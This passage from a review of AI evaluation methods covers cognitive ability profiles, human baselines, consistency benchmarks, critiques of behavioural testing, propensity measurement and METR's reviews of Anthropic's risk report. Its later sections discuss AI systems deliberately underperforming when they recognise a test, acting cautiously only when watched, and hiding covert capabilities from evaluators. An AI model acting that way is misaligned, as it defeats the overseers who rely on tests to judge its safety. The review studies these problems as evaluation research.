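2. **Test people** on the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be large and should represent adults who have at least completed upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States.
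3. **Build a profile** by working out, for each faculty, what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The rule about tools matters because the framework tests whole systems, including any search engine or calculator that comes with them. If a system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for history instead measures how well it searches. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

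The paper gives profiles of three hypothetical systems: one with serious weaknesses, one above the human median on all ten faculties, and one ahead of practically everyone on all ten. The paper describes the second as matching at least half of the sample. It would beat half of the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, fewer than one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to correlate, so the real share would be higher, but such a person would still be unusual.

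The authors say a profile should report three sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be poor or too alike. They may fail to isolate the intended faculty (the problem of construct validity). And a system may give different answers to the same task on repeated attempts.

There are too few good tests to build real profiles. The paper finds large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and notes that many of the better existing tests are public. In March 2026 DeepMind opened a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform. The contest, announced by Burnell and colleagues, offered $200,000 for new tests of those four faculties and executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April, with results due on 1 June.

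Good human data are scarce as well. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found a surprising number of tests that claimed to measure human-like performance without any data from humans. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that two people who checked the private tasks of the original ARC-AGI, a prominent set of visual puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, but that its makers never established an official human baseline under consistent conditions. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, puts human performance at 83.7% based on nine participants. That is far too few to tell whether one version of Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%, is better or worse than the average person. Estimating a percentile takes even more people than estimating an average, especially near the top, because in a sample of 100 a single person separates the 98th percentile from the 99th.

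### Humanity's First Exam and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from November 2026, examines variation between attempts, the framework's third source of uncertainty. Burnell wrote it with eight others, four of whom also worked on the framework. The exam has 544 questions that most people should find easy, sorted into 20 narrow skills, but it is not a cognitive profile in the framework's sense. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

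The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, which test whether a model still succeeds when superficial details change. The main score counts a family only if the model gets all four variants right on repeated attempts. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five scored 100%, so they were evidently able to solve the problems but didn't always do so.

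Their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families, because they pass many more families than they would if the mistakes were random. Passing a family takes 16 correct answers, from four attempts at each of four variants, so a model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass only about 61% of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, mostly errors in counting objects or judging position and direction, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. A user could plan around a weakness like that, as with the self-driving car that struggles only in fog.

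These failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% of families. Its failure rate on ordinary easy questions should be much lower than the one in thirteen that Rojas infers, both because of how the questions were selected and because each family contains four of them.

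### Does a percentile measure capability?

In 2023 Burnell and his co-authors rejected population methods in their paper on Bayesian triangulation. His framework from three years later ranks systems against a population, with item response theory as a suggested way to combine their scores. His position changed less than this suggests, since he also published his own factor analysis of language models in 2023. The 2023 objection also concerned scales that shift as new AI systems appear. A representative sample of adults changes slowly, so a new model would not alter an older model's percentile.

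The percentile would, however, depend on the questions. If an evaluator added a few hundred problems like the one with the coffee mugs to a perception test, people's scores would hardly change, but many models would drop in rank without having become any worse. By the definitions in *Not a Number*, a percentile therefore measures performance rather than capability.

Item response theory would solve only part of this problem, because the evaluator has to estimate each question's difficulty from somebody's answers. Using answers from AI systems would make the scale shift again. The scale would stay steady if the answers came from people, but questions that people find easy would then count as easy for machines too, and Humanity's First Exam contains many exceptions.

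The ADeLe Team makes a related criticism of DeepMind's proposal. It considers the proposal better grounded than some other recent lists of abilities, but argues that the proposal cannot explain or predict results well without general scales of demand. ADeLe has such scales but lacks a comparison with human performance. People rated a sample of its questions, but its published profiles cover only language models, so a score of 4.3 for science doesn't show how a system compares with a typical adult. Evaluators could combine the two approaches by rating DeepMind's tasks on ADeLe's scales, giving the tasks to people and machines, and reporting the level of demand that each can manage.

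### Mitchell's objection to human tests

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article with Burnell, raised a more basic problem in a December 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS conference. In the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she argues that a test can be valid for people and still rest on assumptions that are false for machines. A person who passes a medical licensing exam can usually do many related things that the exam doesn't test. A language model may have seen similar questions in training, or may pick up on accidental patterns in the answers. In either case, its score is poor evidence of whether it can do those other things.

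For example, her own group gave people and several AI models simple grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each one. When people produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models' rule was wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. The models included OpenAI's o3, which newer systems have since overtaken, so the gap may have changed. But the result shows that people and models can get the same score by solving problems in different ways, which may fail in different situations.

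The framework, published three months after the lecture, addresses part of this problem. Private tasks make it harder for a system to succeed from memory, and varied formats make it harder to exploit the quirks of any one test. Burnell and his co-authors also accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, that machines may have abilities people lack, and that researchers still need to show how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work. They differ from Mitchell on the central point, because they use faculties to describe what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses.

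That is a reasonable way to define a faculty, but the evaluator still has to predict how the system will do on tasks outside the test, which depends partly on the mechanism behind its scores. The two simulated fraudsters in the Bayesian study earned high scores with a shortcut that only some of the chick tasks exposed. Mitchell wants evaluators to routinely design control tasks that expose such shortcuts. DeepMind's protocol asks for tasks that isolate each faculty, but it does not list control tasks among its requirements.

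## What ability profiles can and cannot add to safety evaluation

An ability profile could help an evaluator decide where a system is safe to use. The evaluator measures the system's abilities with varied tests, works out what the intended job demands, and compares the two. If the job demands more of some ability than the system has, the system will probably fail, and its owner can keep it out of that job or improve it first. Burden and colleagues, including Burnell, made this claim in their 2023 paper on Bayesian triangulation. By this reasoning, a warehouse robot with weak object permanence should not work where people can step behind a shelf and out of its sight.

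Safety evaluators also care about harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, where the reasoning is reversed. People are safer when the system's ability falls short of what the task demands, so underestimating that ability is dangerous. The group's studies deal almost entirely with harmless tasks, although much of the concern about advanced AI is about harmful ones.

### Burden's case against current safety tests

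In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) argues that the prevailing ways of testing AI are inadequate for safety and that evaluators should learn from the cognitive sciences. He starts from the idea that evaluation is a kind of prediction, because an evaluator who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will do acceptably well on future instances.

General-purpose systems are difficult to test thoroughly because people can combine tasks in endless ways. Burden gives the example of solving an equation through a Latin poem. The number of tests needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. With ten settings per feature, three features give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. No benchmark can cover every combination, so the evaluator has to infer something about the system that carries over to untested cases.

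Ordinary benchmarks often don't support such an inference. HELM, the collection Burnell used for his factor analysis, tested whether models could tell positive from negative opinions, but only in film reviews. Burden imagines a program that ignores the review, identifies the film and looks up its average rating. It might score well without being able to judge the tone of a text.

He also criticises "evals", the safety tests run by AI companies and by independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. These often rely on red teams, people who try to provoke bad behaviour. The developer retrains the model to remove whatever the red team finds, which in effect produces a new system that needs testing. If the red team finds nothing, it may have missed the problem.

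Burden thinks the focus on "dangerous capabilities" is a mistake. The skills needed to write malware also help people defend against it, and most people are able to do serious harm but don't. He would rather identify the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour. Too little ability can also be dangerous, for example in a system that provides medical care. These are fair points, but tests for dangerous capabilities are still useful, because a system's incentives matter much less if it cannot carry out an attack.

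His evidence for the alternative is weaker than his criticism. He cites the 2023 work on object permanence as promising, but it used simulated agents. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to apply such methods to very general systems, and that researchers still have to learn to predict dangerous behaviour as well as success. He considers good evaluation necessary but not sufficient for safety, and wants international rules requiring developers to follow independent evaluators' recommendations.

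### Upper bounds

Earlier in 2024, Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* had called for more rigorous safety tests. Like Burnell's group, Apollo wants evaluators to ask whether they are measuring the right thing and to test under a wide range of conditions. But Apollo puts more weight on upper bounds, meaning the most a system could do if someone drew out its best performance.

Upper bounds on a model's abilities are hard to establish because results depend on how the evaluator prompts the model. Apollo cites a 2023 study in which small changes to prompt format shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An ability estimate from ADeLe should stay the same when the mix of questions changes, but a better prompt could still raise it.

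The estimate also marks the level of demand at which a system succeeds half the time, but a much lower success rate may be too high for a harmful task. On the logistic scale used in the measurement layouts, a system whose ability is 2 units below the demand has a 12% chance of success. With ten independent attempts, it has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

Apollo wants evaluators to be able to offer statistical guarantees, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad outcome under normal use. To show this with 95% confidence from test results alone, an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials that are representative of normal use and produce no bad outcomes. An ability profile might reduce that number by combining evidence from different tasks, but the guarantee would then depend on the profile's equations being right.

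Finding an upper bound on a system's ability also requires tasks that the system fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound but could not establish one. The Animal-AI tasks had likewise been too easy for Ironbar. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends among earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

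### Lessons from transport and medicine

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from industries with a long record of safety testing in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. Those industries test products before release and monitor them afterwards. For example, reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Safety measures also change with experience, as when European crash standards came to cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as the people in the car.

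Weidinger and her co-authors agree with Burnell's group that evaluators need clear concepts, valid measures and several kinds of evidence. But they also call for public institutions with the money to run large tests, and for studies of how people use AI. For example, a model may write working code that its users misunderstand and misapply. An ability profile would not reveal this, but monitoring after release could, and developers could then add a test of whether people can follow the code. Weidinger's group is also wary of measuring "general intelligence" and prefers measures tied to particular uses.

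Burnell and colleagues accept part of this argument in the 2026 framework he led at DeepMind. They write that cognitive tests are no substitute for end-to-end deployment tests, in which the whole system does the work it is meant to do. They expect deployment tests to inform decisions about release, and cognitive tests to help explain failures and guide improvements. That is a narrower role for cognitive tests than in the 2023 paper, which proposed using inferred abilities to judge where a system is safe. They also want evaluators to measure speed, since a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a hazard in time to avoid it.

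### Is behaviour evidence of ability?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have warned that people readily see intelligence in machines that lack it. Building on their warnings, Rushing (2024) argues in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* that success on a test is evidence of a cognitive ability only if there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. One such reason would be symbol grounding, a connection between the system's words and things in the world.

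Rushing rejects this rule because it has an absurd consequence, illustrated by the made-up numbers below. Each is the probability that a system understands language, given its test result and whether it has symbol grounding.

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has symbol grounding | 80% | 60% |
| Lacks symbol grounding | 40% | 20% |

As the critics would expect, passing raises the probability in both rows, and grounding raises it in both columns. But the rule also requires the test result alone to leave the overall probability unchanged, say at 50%. For that to happen, the chance that the system has symbol grounding must be 25% after a pass and 75% after a fail. Failing the test would therefore make grounding more likely, so a rubbish bin would become a better candidate for it by not answering questions. Rushing shows that a softer rule, which treats behaviour as very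 weak evidence, usually leads to the same problem.

He recommends weighing the different ways a system could have produced the behaviour, and revising theories of cognition when the behaviour is surprising. Control tasks also help to distinguish between possible explanations, and Burden and colleagues require a test battery to control for alternatives. These methods work only for explanations somebody has thought of, as the simulated fraudsters showed.

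In his 2024 paper, Burden shares Mitchell's concern that a test can be valid for people but not for machines. He hopes researchers will learn to supplement behavioural tests by examining the computations inside a network.

Burnell's framework describes only what a system accomplishes, which avoids the question of whether the system understands. But how the system produces its results may still affect its safety in unfamiliar conditions.

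### When a system does not try

Failure on a test shows inability only if the system performed as well as it could. A system that recognises a test might underperform or behave differently than it would in real use. Success is stronger evidence, since a system that solves a hard new problem must have some way of solving it. The reason for a failure may not matter much for a useful job, because a system that won't do the job is no more suitable than one that can't. But if the task is harmful, the evaluator needs to know that the system lacks the ability.

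Rushing sets this problem aside, but Burden discusses it. He compares it to the way people change their behaviour when they think someone is watching, and he doubts that any purely behavioural test could withstand a truly advanced system that hid its intentions. A measurement layout would count deliberate failures as low ability, possibly with a narrow margin of uncertainty, because its equations are based on the assumption that the system is trying. The 2023 simulation can't show how well the method would handle them, because its agents' results came directly from their rules and they had no hidden ability to hold back.

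A profile might still expose some cases of underperformance. If a system is good at planning, memory and programming but fails a task that seems to require only those abilities, the evaluator has a reason to investigate. The evaluator may have overlooked something else the task requires, or the system may have performed below its ability. This check would miss a system that underperformed consistently across related tasks.

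### Measuring what a system tends to do

A system's behavior also depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Burnell and his DeepMind co-authors give willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as examples. They write that propensities will significantly affect how safe a system is and call for robust ways to measure them, but their framework does not include a full account of them.

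They point to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Hernández-Orallo but not Burnell. In the usual models of ability, more is always better, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity such as risk-taking. One of the paper's examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, while a system between the two extremes takes the 50% chance of $30, which is the best choice.

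Each task therefore has a lower and an upper limit for the propensity, and success is likely between them:

Chance of success = A × σ(a × (propensity − lower limit)) × σ(a × (upper limit − propensity))

Here σ is the logistic function, a sets how sharply the chance falls near the limits, and A scales the peak to 100%. With no upper limit, the formula reduces to a standard one for ability.

The researchers instructed 12 language models to lean one way or the other, to varying degrees, on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. The measured propensities mostly followed the instructions closely. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion on a scale from −3 to 3, which makes it extremely risk-seeking.

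Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether adding propensities to ADeLe's 18 ratings improves forecasts of whether models will answer correctly. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities made no reliable difference when the forecasting model had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks left out of training, it raised the forecasting score by 0.019, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gain is small, though forecasts improved for 10 of the 12 models. Because the test covered only correct answers, it does not show that the method can predict harmful conduct. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they did not test.

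*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method in October to 28 propensities, including need for power, altruism and conformity. The questions are set in high-risk contexts such as cybersecurity and financial advice. One language model wrote 8,376 questions with intended lower and upper limits, and another rated the limits without seeing the intended ones. Both limits matched exactly on only 30.5% of the questions, and both were within one level on 83.2%. A one-level error matters because each question is supposed to distinguish between two neighbouring levels. The paper releases the questions but does not yet measure any system with them.

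If a system can tell when it is being tested, that is an even bigger problem for measuring its propensities than for measuring its abilities. It cannot fake the ability to solve a hard problem, but it could behave cautiously whenever it recognises a test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on estimates of ability. The first claim in its section on misalignment, roughly the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations Anthropic lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

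In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on the internal version of that report.

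Any reassurance based on limited abilities weakens as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November and drew on much more non-public data, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

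An ability profile could make such a judgement more precise by identifying which weaknesses keep the risk low. In its June tests, METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on poor measures of success. Developers have good commercial reasons to fix both faults. If a model's safety depends on weaknesses like these, evaluators should remeasure each one in every new model, using tasks hard enough to show where the model still fails.
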